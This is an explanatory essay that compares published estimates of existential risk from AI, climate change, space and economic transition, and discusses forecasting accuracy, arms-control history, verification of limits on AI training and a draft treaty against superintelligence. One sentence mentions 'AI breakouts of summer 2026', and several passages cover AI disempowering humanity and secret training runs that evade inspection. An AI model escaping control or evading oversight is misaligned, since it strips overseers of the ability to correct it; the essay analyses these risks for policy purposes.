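The philosopher Toby Ord published the best-known estimates in *The Precipice* (2020). They are his own judgements of the chance of an existential catastrophe within a hundred years: 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human values, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, 1 in 1,000 each from climate change and nuclear war, and 1 in 6 in total. In a 2024 talk he said that the risk from climate change had fallen, the risk of nuclear war had risen, and the news on AI was mixed, but he did not publish a new table of estimates.

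From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions (*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*). Participants estimated the chance that various causes would kill at least 10% of humanity within a five-year period, and the chance of extinction, which the organisers defined as fewer than 5,000 survivors. Specialists put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6% and superforecasters put it at 1%, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

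Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported that experts saw about a one in three chance that superintelligent AI would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The largest recent survey of AI researchers, in 2023, had 2,778 respondents, 1,321 of whom estimated the probability that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median estimate was 5%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority with very high estimates pulled the mean up to 16.2%.

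Only about one in seven of the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to the 2023 survey took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main US association for AI research, declined because he thought many of the questions assumed an "existential-risk perspective". The organiser argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

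Metaculus, a forecasting website open to anyone, hosts linked questions about global catastrophe. Users estimate the chance that the world's population will fall by at least 10% within five years and, if it does, the chance that a particular cause, such as AI or climate change, will be responsible. If they put the chance of such a fall at 20% and climate change's share at 5%, the implied risk from climate change is 1%. Users earn points for accuracy, but no one could receive points after an extinction, so the points give users little reason to forecast extinction honestly.

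RAND, a US research organisation, assessed global catastrophic risks for the Department of Homeland Security in 2024. It covered AI, asteroids and comets, severe climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and supervolcanoes, and judged that the overall risk was likely to grow over the next decade because of human activity. It gave no probability for a catastrophe from AI.

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. In a scenario of slow progress, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in a rapid one it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert put the probability by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. For a catastrophe from any cause,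 the median estimate in the rapid scenario was 15%.

In the other study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk and thought 18 had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if current trends continued. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) gives the definition of catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

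### The figures side by side

The table leaves a cell empty where the source gives no figure for that area. Figures for groups are medians.

| Source | Event | AI | Climate | Space | Economic transition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | 10% | 0.1% | | |
| Halstead, 2022 | Extinction caused directly by warming | | Below about 0.001% | | |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 3% | | | |
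| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | | | |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 12% | | | |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | | | |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no date | 5% | | | |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2% (slow progress) or 10% (rapid) | | | |
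| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 2026 | Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm, within five years | Over 10% for several risks | | | Over 10% |

The only estimate for the economic transition covers harm from inequality and unemployment caused by AI. Its threshold of $100 billion is low, at less than a thousandth of what the world produces in a year. An ordinary recession could easily pass it, so the estimate gives almost no information about a permanent loss of human influence. For space, Ord estimated the risk from asteroids at about one in a million, but asteroids are a natural hazard, not a result of what people do in space.

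The cells for space and the economic transition are empty because nobody asked about them, which does not mean the risk is zero. A ranking that used only these figures would put AI first and climate change second, and would leave out the other two or put them last. The tournament's figures suggest a rough ceiling for space. If specialists put extinction from any cause at 6% and extinction from AI at 3%, about 3% remains for everything else, including nuclear war and pandemics. Subtracting medians from different groups is inexact, but a large risk of extinction from space would be hard to reconcile with these figures. This ceiling does not apply to the economic transition, because people could lose their influence permanently without going extinct.

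### Why specialists and superforecasters disagree about AI

In the tournament, AI specialists put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times higher than superforecasters did. FRI later brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. According to *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a "concerned" group of specialists put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, while a "sceptical" group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Neither group moved far towards the other, even after long discussion.

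This gap is hard to close because, to move from 0.12% to 20%, a sceptic would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear in a world heading for catastrophe than in one that is not, and few events before 2030 could provide it. The participants looked for short-term questions whose answers would change their minds, but they expected the answer to one of the best to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

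The two groups agreed more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe effects, such as extinction or a major fall in population, within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. In FRI's 2026 survey, superforecasters were slightly more worried than experts about smaller harms, giving a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, against the experts' 62%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could become extremely dangerous and how well people would respond.

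Selection probably explains some of the gap, because people who expect AI to be harmless rarely make a career of preventing disasters or attend talks about them. Among the tournament's specialists, 42% had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about AI, compared with 9% of superforecasters. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers from the existential risk and AI safety communities gave a median estimate of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The audience at a public event at Harvard on the subject gave about 50%.

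Superforecasters may instead be wrong because they learn to start from how often similar events have happened, and humanity has never gone extinct. This works well for elections and wars, which have many precedents, but provides little guidance on an unprecedented technology. Nobody has a track record of forecasting events 75 years ahead, either.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

Some of the shorter-term forecasts can now be checked. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a writer on AI who co-founded 80,000 Hours, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised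 revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

Todd's own forecasts were also too slow. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians may take several years to validate it formally.

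Forecasters did better in other checks. According to Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly*, AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had judged the pace of the next six years about right. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40%, against an actual score of 40.7%, though forecasters underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. Todd accepts that most forecasters, himself included, were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. He says he made his early errors partly because he was unsure whether a faster trend that began in 2024 would last. Many of the misses probably share this cause, so they are weaker evidence of bad judgement than the same number of unrelated mistakes.

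Among experts who answered the Forecasting Research Institute's questions in both 2025 and 2026, the share who thought AI would most likely be "the technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

Underestimating progress is not the same as underestimating danger. FRI's 2026 figures can show how much the first error could affect the second. Suppose only the slow and rapid scenarios are possible, and let r be the chance of the rapid one. The overall risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 is then

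2% × (1 − r) + 10% × r

If r is 25%, this gives 4%. A forecaster who decides that progress has been faster than expected and raises r to 50% should raise the estimate to 6%. Even certainty of rapid progress gives only 10%. Whether the 10% is right matters more, and a record of predicting test scores cannot settle that. In the 2022 tournament, people who predicted the following three years more accurately were not clearly more or less worried about the long run.

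AI does not yet provide independent estimates of these risks. AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says researchers still need to find out how well they do on less ordinary ones. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the 2023 survey question. The models' estimates were about 10%, but Kauk warns that they were probably reproducing their training data, which includes the published surveys.

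### Four common errors

Many comparisons list risks over different time horizons in the same column. If the risk is the same every year, a 10% risk over a century is only about 0.5% over five years, far less than a 10% risk within five years. This conversion can mislead when the risk changes from year to year. If FRI's 10% risk by 2100 in the rapid scenario were spread evenly, about 0.6% would fall before the end of 2030. The experts gave 1%, so they expect more of the risk to come early.

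People also confuse extinction with other catastrophes. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) points out that the media often report Ord's 1 in 6 as a chance of extinction, although it includes permanent collapse and permanent tyranny. Lists of "doom" estimates have the same problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individuals' estimates from below 0.01% (the AI researcher Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that definitions of doom vary. Its entry for Dario Amodei is 10–25%. But *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as estimating the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization", which humanity might recover from.

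*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes, each of which needs its own explanation. It gives no overall probability.

Counting only direct harm makes some risks look too small. Suppose there is a 5% chance this century of a nuclear war that kills a tenth of humanity, and severe warming would raise it to 6%. A table of direct causes would list the extra percentage point under nuclear war and add nothing under climate change. Halstead's low figure for climate change leaves out such indirect effects. If blinded satellites led to a war, the table would similarly list the harm under war rather than space. But counting every catastrophe a risk contributes to can make that risk look too large. Some of FRI's respondents thought AI would be involved in almost every future catastrophe,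 and counting all of those as AI risk would leave almost nothing for the other causes.

Every estimate assumes something about what governments and companies will do. Ord's figures allow for the possibility that people will take the risks seriously, and he wrote that they would otherwise be substantially higher. Two forecasters might agree that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% if governments respond well and 20% if they do not. One is 95% sure of a good response and puts the overall risk at about 2%. The other is 50% sure and puts it at 10.5%. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about how likely governments are to respond well. A government that took the 2% estimate as a reason not to respond would make it too low, because the estimate assumes that a good response is very likely.

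The 2026 expert study reduces this problem by giving separate results for current trends and for a scenario with practical safety measures. Even with those measures, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 10% for five risks, including dangerous capabilities and the concentration of power.

### Should anyone put numbers on existential risk?

Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp think the usual methods are badly flawed. Kemp's objection to Ord's climate estimate applies to all of Ord's figures, since they measure threats to humanity's long-term potential and people disagree about what that potential is. Someone who thinks humanity should spread through the galaxy might count a peaceful, low-technology future as a catastrophe, while others would be happy with it. Cremer and Kemp also ask how large a loss of potential has to be, and how certain it has to be to last, before it counts as a catastrophe.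 Two people can therefore give different probabilities because they are unknowingly judging different events.

They also argue that numbers make guesses look scientific. They say Ord's figure for AI relies on a survey of machine learning researchers that is of doubtful use for this purpose. In one test of survey wording, the general public's median estimate of extinction risk fell from 5% to 1 in 15 million when the organisers rephrased the question.

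They also object that searching for a single cause of extinction favours speculative risks. Nobody has built the AI system that people fear, so it is easy to imagine ways for it to kill everyone and hard to rule them out. Evidence constrains claims about how climate change could do so much more tightly. This is a fair warning about any comparison of the four areas. But a lack of evidence can hide a large danger as easily as a small one, and people cannot wait for data on a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

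Cremer and Kemp object most strongly to multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous stakes. Bostrom has argued from a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people could live in the future. Suppose a project lowers existential risk by one part in 10²⁰. On those figures, it saves

0.01 × 10⁵⁴ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³² expected lives

which would outweigh any benefit to the 8 billion people alive today. Nobody could measure a change of one part in 10²⁰, so almost any project could claim to have made one.

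The usual reply is that decisions need some number. A government that refuses to estimate a risk still decides how much to spend on it, and in doing so treats the risk as large or small. Cremer and Kemp's own proposals also require judgements of probability, even if nobody writes them down. They want researchers to ask how much a given process adds to the overall likelihood of extinction, and they suggest ignoring risks below some threshold of plausibility.

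A decision rarely needs an exact figure. Suppose a government would pay for a safety programme if the chance of an AI catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity was above 1%. The tournament's superforecasters put that chance at 2% and the specialists put it at 12%, so the government could fund the programme without settling which group was right. If it cared only about extinction and kept the same threshold, the specialists' estimate of 3% would still justify the programme, but the superforecasters' 0.38% would not. Scher and colleagues reason this way when they say that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify an international halt to the development of superintelligence. Their case would be as strong at 30%, but anyone who accepts the superforecasters' 0.38% would need a separate argument for such a costly measure.

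The reply works only where there is a range of estimates to compare with the threshold. For AI, that range is wide but usable. For space and for the permanent loss of human influence, readers have to judge the proposed path to catastrophe directly, and a made-up percentage would not help them.

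## Estimating how much risk better coordination would remove

The size of a risk is a poor guide to how much of it comes from coordination failure. Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, point out that none of the known ways to deflect an asteroid would work on one big enough to cause human extinction. Even if every space agency cooperated perfectly, they could not stop such an asteroid with those methods. The smaller risk of a debris cascade, by contrast, would come largely from operators ignoring the risk they impose on one another.

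*A critique of The Precipice* similarly complains that Ord estimates the size of each risk in his book but says little about how easily people could reduce it. Ord recommends dividing resources in proportion to the size of each risk when nobody knows which risks are easier to reduce. The critique argues that people do know something about this, because biological risks mostly need engineering and regulation, whereas nobody yet knows how to align very advanced AI. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI could therefore include less removable risk than his 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics.

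### Ord's formula and avoidable risk

Ord measures a risk factor by asking how far total existential risk would fall if the factor disappeared. Let X be an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years and f the level of a factor such as great-power war. If f_sq is the level expected as things stand and f_min is the lowest achievable level, the factor contributes

Pr(X | f = f_sq) − Pr(X | f = f_min)

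Ord guesses that removing any chance of great-power war would cut total existential risk by about a tenth, because states would cooperate more and build fewer weapons. He puts total risk at 1 in 6, so a tenth of it is about 1.7 percentage points. He estimates that climate change, as a risk factor, adds between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, mainly by straining governments and using up their capacity to solve other problems.

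The formula needs to be read causally, because peaceful worlds may also be richer or better governed, and those traits could lower the risk by themselves. A commenter in *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors* says that probabilities alone do not capture what causes what. Ord avoids this problem by imagining a button that removes war.

Avoidable risk applies the same subtraction to coordination:

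avoidable risk = Pr(X | present coordination) − Pr(X | best feasible coordination)

The second term assumes the best coordination that states and companies could realistically achieve, since assuming perfect cooperation would make nearly every man-made risk look avoidable. *The AI Risk Spectrum* treats coordination failure as an amplifier that makes misuse, misalignment and other AI risks more likely and more severe. That effect is already part of their probabilities, so coordination failure doesn't need its own row in a table of risks.

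### Why the shares can add up to more than 100%

To use invented numbers, suppose an AI catastrophe requires two failures. There is a 20% chance that researchers do not find a reliable way to control very capable AI in time. If they don't, there is a 50% chance that developers build the AI anyway because they cannot agree to wait. The risk of catastrophe is then 20% × 50%, or 10%.

| | Chance of technical failure | Chance of coordination failure, given technical failure | Risk of catastrophe |
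|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 20% | 50% | 10% |
| Best feasible coordination | 20% | 30% | 6% |
| Better safety research | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Both | 10% | 30% | 3% |

Better coordination alone removes 4 points of risk and better research alone removes 5, but together they remove only 7, because either would prevent some of the same catastrophes. If the research succeeds first, coordination removes only 2 more.

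Either perfect coordination or a perfect technical solution would remove all 10 points. Coordination failure and technical failure therefore each account for 100% of the risk, and their shares add up to 200%. Ord makes the same point about risk factors, whose shares overlap and need not add up to 100%. AI risk can be both a coordination problem and a technical problem, and calling it either one doesn't establish which remedy deserves more money.

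The shares can also add up to less than 100%. Suppose either failure alone would cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent 50% chance. The total risk is 75%. Preventing one failure still leaves a 50% risk, so each failure's share is only a third. AI would be closer to this case if a careful developer with no rivals could still lose control of its system.

### What treaties have achieved

An estimate of the best feasible coordination should start from what states have managed before. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a systematic review of treaties' effects. They found 224 quantitative studies among 24,096 records from 11 databases, as Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 of the studies gave enough detail to be combined, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, according to Nautilus'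 *Do International Treaties Work?*.

Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect on average. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, report that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, including an increase in child labour. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences for breaking them.

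Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design feature that seemed to help was enforcement, including financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. Treaties also seemed to work better when fewer countries negotiated them, perhaps because each extra country may want weaker terms.

The best treaty could do better than these averages. The finding about enforcement may partly reflect selection, since states accept penalties most readily for promises they already expect to keep. The finding about transparency looks bad for AI agreements that rely on inspections, but the study pools different kinds of problem, and seeing what others do should help much more in a stag hunt than in a prisoner's dilemma. Averages are of very little use for judging treaties meant to prevent a nuclear war, because nobody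 can count the wars a treaty prevented.

The recent record is no better. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that talks on a plastics treaty collapsed in August 2025, and that Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater described a wider pattern of "institutional paralysis", with many meetings and little real effect.

### Why the Montreal Protocol worked

CFCs, once common in refrigerators, destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Every country wanted to keep both the ozone layer and its cheap CFCs, and before the 1987 Montreal Protocol many economists thought no treaty could solve such a problem, according to Jehn (2026). Countries have since phased out over 99% of ozone-depleting substances, as Geographical reports, and WMO (2025) says the ozone layer is on track to recover in the coming decades.

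Members of the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with outsiders in CFCs and products containing them. Once the main producers had joined, a country that stayed out could hardly buy the chemicals. Rich countries gave poorer ones more time to comply and paid their costs of doing so through a fund. All 142 developing countries had phased out CFCs by 2010, according to the International Science Council. The first limits could be modest because members met regularly to tighten them.

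Having only a few dominant producers helped. DuPont, which had a quarter of the market, patented a process for making the leading substitute in 1980, according to Dialogue Earth, and later backed a ban that would send customers to its new product. The negotiators still fought over who would gain. European countries, which exported about 40% of their production, wanted to limit only production. They could have met that limit by cutting exports while still supplying their own customers, according to ADST, an archive of interviews with American diplomats. The rival proposal was to limit each country's net supply, meaning production plus imports minus exports.

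The atmospheric scientist Laura Revell told Axios (*Ozone layer on track for full recovery after UN treaty "success story"*, 2025) that emissions at the rate of the 1970s and early 1980s would have destroyed almost the entire ozone layer by mid-century. Using that scenario as the baseline overstates the treaty's effect, because the United States, Canada, Norway, Sweden and Finland had already begun to regulate CFCs. The effect should be measured against what countries would have done without a treaty, which nobody can observe.

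The protocol had failures too. American farmers successfully lobbied to delay a ban on methyl bromide, a poison used to sterilise soil, by warning of "significant market disruption", but the chemical turned out to be fairly easy to replace. In the 2010s, levels of some banned substances slowly rose again. Scientists could detect the rise because the gases spread through the atmosphere. By 2020, levels were falling.

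Jehn doubts that climate negotiators could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions, since making almost any product involves fossil fuels. AI is closer to CFCs because few companies can make the most advanced chips, so members of a treaty could refuse to supply outsiders. But DuPont had a substitute for CFCs to sell, whereas a company like Anthropic or OpenAI depends on its frontier models. A secret training run would also be harder to detect than secret CFC production, which releases gas that can be measured in the air.

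### Verifying limits on nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear arms control has had the advantage that satellites can see missile silos, bombers and submarine bases. The New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. They exchanged data and could carry out up to 18 on-site inspections a year. These measures helped each side see what the other was doing, but could not make either side stay in the treaty. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty's final term ended in February 2026.

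Inspectors can also miss nuclear activities that a country does not declare. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of its declared nuclear sites while it ran a secret weapons programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans a whole class of weapons but does not provide for routine inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Negotiators spent years on an inspection system, which the United States rejected in 2001. In 2020 the convention had four staff and a smaller budget than an average McDonald's, according to Wiblin and colleagues.

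Biology is also harder to inspect, because the same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, and a tiny sample can grow into a stockpile. Requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders would be a partial remedy. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* argues that states could require this just by clarifying existing law, but says even that would probably be difficult in the present political climate.

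A ban can also draw attention to a weapon. An earlier treaty against biological weapons led to Japan's Second World War programme, because Japanese planners reasoned that anything the Western powers wanted to outlaw must be especially effective.

AI combines both verification problems. Training a frontier model takes thousands of expensive chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide, but a developer could conceal a better algorithm on a memory stick.

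### A draft treaty to prevent superintelligence

The most detailed proposal is a draft agreement that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025. The United States and China would lead it, and other countries would join. It would limit the total computation in an AI training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

| Size of training run | Rule |
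|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The upper limit is only about a quarter of what it took to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would exempt specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at a realistic 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, they would take two weeks to reach 10²² FLOP and four years to reach 10²⁴. A small group could therefore do minor work unsupervised but could hardly complete a banned run.

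Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and informants. Chip factories would report what they made, and inspectors would have continuous physical access to data centres. Countries that broke the rules would face sanctions, and members could then use other means to disrupt a dangerous project. Scher and colleagues do not specify those means, which could include sabotage or military force.

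The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. This is probably its most controversial part, but the limits on chips depend on it. Scher and colleagues cite evidence that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, 16 chips could do in eight weeks what used to take them four years. A single invention can also reduce the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it by a factor of about seven.

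States would check the research ban by interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues think this is practical because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But a few people could break the ban in an ordinary office, which makes it much more like the Biological Weapons Convention than like New START.

The agreement could fail in several other ways:

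- **A member could run a secret project.** A government that merely suspected one might abandon the treaty to avoid losing the race.
- **A member could leave openly.** Its chips would still exist, so it could resume large training runs quickly.
- **Too few countries could join.** Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries that they did not enforce elsewhere would last perhaps a couple of years.
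- **It could come too late.** The plan is meant to stop progress before AI can automate AI research. Developers already use AI for a growing share of that work, and the draft's designers accept that after this point states would also have to control how people run existing models, which would be more intrusive.

### Research on verification

Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that AI chips should occasionally record a digital fingerprint of the model they are training. The owner would later have to show inspectors a permitted training run that produced the same fingerprints. Inspectors would need to examine only a sample of chips. If a country used 1% of its chips for a banned run, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of the chips used. Sampling cannot detect chips that inspectors don't know about, which is why so much of the draft agreement is about finding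 existing chips.

Mauricio Baker and colleagues described six verification methods in 2025, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. They consider the methods largely independent. If each had a 30% chance of catching a violation, the six together would have an 88% chance. The combined chance would be lower if the methods failed together, as they might in a state that controlled the buildings, the equipment and the staff. Baker and colleagues also warn that engineers have not yet built or tested many of the devices.

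This research makes limits on large data centres look feasible in principle. It gives much less reason to think that limits on algorithms are feasible, and it doesn't show that governments would admit inspectors.

### How far would a treaty lower the risk?

Forecasters have published many estimates of AI risk but few of how much a treaty would change it. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey provides a rough starting point. The median expert in it put the risk at 10% if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow. A treaty that turned rapid progress into slow progress might remove up to 8 percentage points of risk, or 4 if it had an even chance of working.

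However, the experts were not forecasting the effects of a treaty, so their estimates raise the same causal problem as Ord's formula. Progress in the survey's slow scenario could be slow because the technology is difficult, whereas a treaty would hold back technology that could advance quickly. The danger might therefore return if the treaty collapsed. On the other hand, a world able to agree on such a treaty might handle other dangers better. The 8 points are best used as a reminder of how much could be at stake, and they refer to the risk of a global catastrophe, not extinction.

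The value of a delay also depends on how people use it. Scher and colleagues would keep the limits until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over many years, which could take decades. They think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

### Does agreement need a crisis?

Some of the best-known agreements followed a scare. Kennedy and Khrushchev set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis, when slow communication had made the danger worse. The Montreal Protocol came two years after scientists reported the ozone hole, which was much larger than anyone had expected.

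But the ozone hole was a warning rather than a disaster, and much of the work came before its discovery. Several countries had already restricted CFCs. In March 1985, two months before the finding was published, governments signed the Vienna Convention, which required no cuts but set up shared monitoring and research. The scare sped up a process that already had scientists, institutions and a draft plan.

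States have also agreed on limits before any crisis. They signed the Outer Space Treaty before anyone had reached the Moon, and in 1995 they banned blinding laser weapons before armies had used them widely. But states had to change little under most of these agreements. The United States had given up its biological weapons three years before the 1972 convention against them, and that convention had no inspections. This record suggests that states will agree early to limits that barely constrain them, but seldom accept burdensome limits and intrusive inspections without a scare.

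A scare does not always lead to binding limits. The AI breakouts of summer 2026 led only to a voluntary accord and steps towards a hotline. Histories of successful treaties also leave out the crises that led to no treaty.

Coordination can remove less risk if countries wait for a crisis before acting, because some catastrophes may come without a smaller one first. In the invented example, the best feasible coordination removed 4 of the 10 points of risk. If only half of the possible catastrophes would follow a clear warning, a treaty that countries would agree to only after a warning would remove about 2. Scher and colleagues therefore suggest starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, much as the Vienna Convention did, and having the text of a stronger agreement ready in case leaders decide to act.

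## Ranking the four risks

Dasdan has ranked close counterparts of all four areas with a "Tragedy Index". He grades each problem on the five conditions he uses to identify coordination failures. A grade of low counts as 10, medium as 100, high as 1,000 and extreme as 10,000. The index is the geometric mean of the five numbers:

ι = (I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅)^(1/5)

Dasdan multiplies the grades because he wants the index to be zero if any condition is absent.

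| | Number of parties | Harm to others | Incentive to defect | Collective loss | Difficulty of enforcement | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformative AI | High | High | Extreme | Extreme | Extreme | 3,981 |
| Climate change | High | High | Medium | Extreme | High | 1,000 |
| Productivity competition | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 251 |
| Space debris | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | High | 158 |

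Two of the counterparts match their risks only loosely. Productivity competition is about long working hours rather than a permanent loss of human influence, and space debris doesn't cover weapons or claims beyond Earth.

### Testing the index

The scores follow correctly from the grades. If the grades are numbered from 1 to 4, the index is 10 raised to the power of the average grade. AI averages 3.6 and climate change 3.0, so AI's score is about four times as high. Dasdan first described this gap as "orders of magnitude" and corrected the description in November 2026. The factor of four depends on his choice of base, which he calls somewhat arbitrary. With a base of 2, AI would score only one and a half times as high as climate change.

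The order of the four areas is more robust than the gaps between them. An ordinary average of the same numbers keeps the same order, with 6,400 for AI, 2,620 for climate change, 460 for productivity and 280 for debris. The ranking still depends on the grades, which are Dasdan's own judgements. Moving one grade by one step multiplies or divides a score by 1.58, enough to put debris level with productivity.

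Climate change ranks three steps below AI, but two of AI's grades are open to question. Dasdan grades the number of parties in AI as high because he counts everyone who develops or deploys it, as well as states. If he counted only the few frontier developers, the grade could be low, as it is for nuclear rivalry. He also grades enforcement as extremely difficult, although he accepts that inspectors could observe some large-scale computing. Lowering the first grade by two steps and the second by one would reduce AI's score to 1,000, the same as climate change.

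Dasdan gives a separate score for present-day AI competition, in which companies that fall behind can still recover. He originally put this score near 1,000, but his grades produce 1,585, the figure in the current version of the paper. Climate change would have the same score if any one of its grades below extreme rose by one step.

More seriously, the index mixes the difficulty of coordinating with the size of the loss. Without the grade for collective loss, climate change is only one step ahead of productivity instead of three. A larger loss can even make coordination easier. In repeated play, a state that gains 1 from breaking an agreement and loses 1 in every later year will keep the agreement if it values next year at least half as much as this one. If it would lose 9 a year, it only has to value next year a tenth as much. Dasdan's own analysis of repeated games implies this, but a larger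 loss always raises the score in his index.

Bank runs also score 1,000, even though deposit insurance prevents most of them. Dasdan grades each problem as it would be without its remedy, so the index gives little information about how hard a remedy would be to introduce.

### The price of anarchy

The price of anarchy is an older measure of what a lack of coordination costs:

price of anarchy = best possible total payoff / total payoff in the worst equilibrium

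In the fishing example, two states get 6 in total if both restrain themselves and 2 if both overfish, so the price of anarchy is 3.

Estimates for satellites vary widely. In Rao and colleagues' model, the best fee makes the space industry about five times as valuable, a ratio of about 5. *Space Debris Removal* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2018) models two operators who decide every ten years, over a century, how much debris to remove. When removing an object costs a tenth as much as losing a satellite and one operator owns 60% of the satellites, competition raises total costs by about 6%, or by up to 11% if the operators have to fix their plans at the start. If one operator owns 90% of the satellites, it removes about as much debris as a single planner would, and the extra cost disappears.

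*Oligopoly competition between satellite constellations will reduce economic welfare from orbit use* also finds a modest loss, estimating that well-regulated public utilities would raise the yearly benefits from satellite constellations by up to 12% compared with two competing operators. Rao and colleagues' ratio is much larger, probably because they model open entry by many companies, each of which bears little of the harm it causes. The ratios also measure different things, since Klima and colleagues compare costs while the others compare benefits.

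For AI, Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies in a race. It starts with AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Racing companies get there in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe on the way. A common rule on how much computing power goes to research would stretch the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 4.1%. Gan discounts future payoffs by 0.25% a month, so the price of anarchy is

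(0.959 × e^(−0.0025 × 69)) / (0.25 × e^(−0.0025 × 18)) ≈ 3.4

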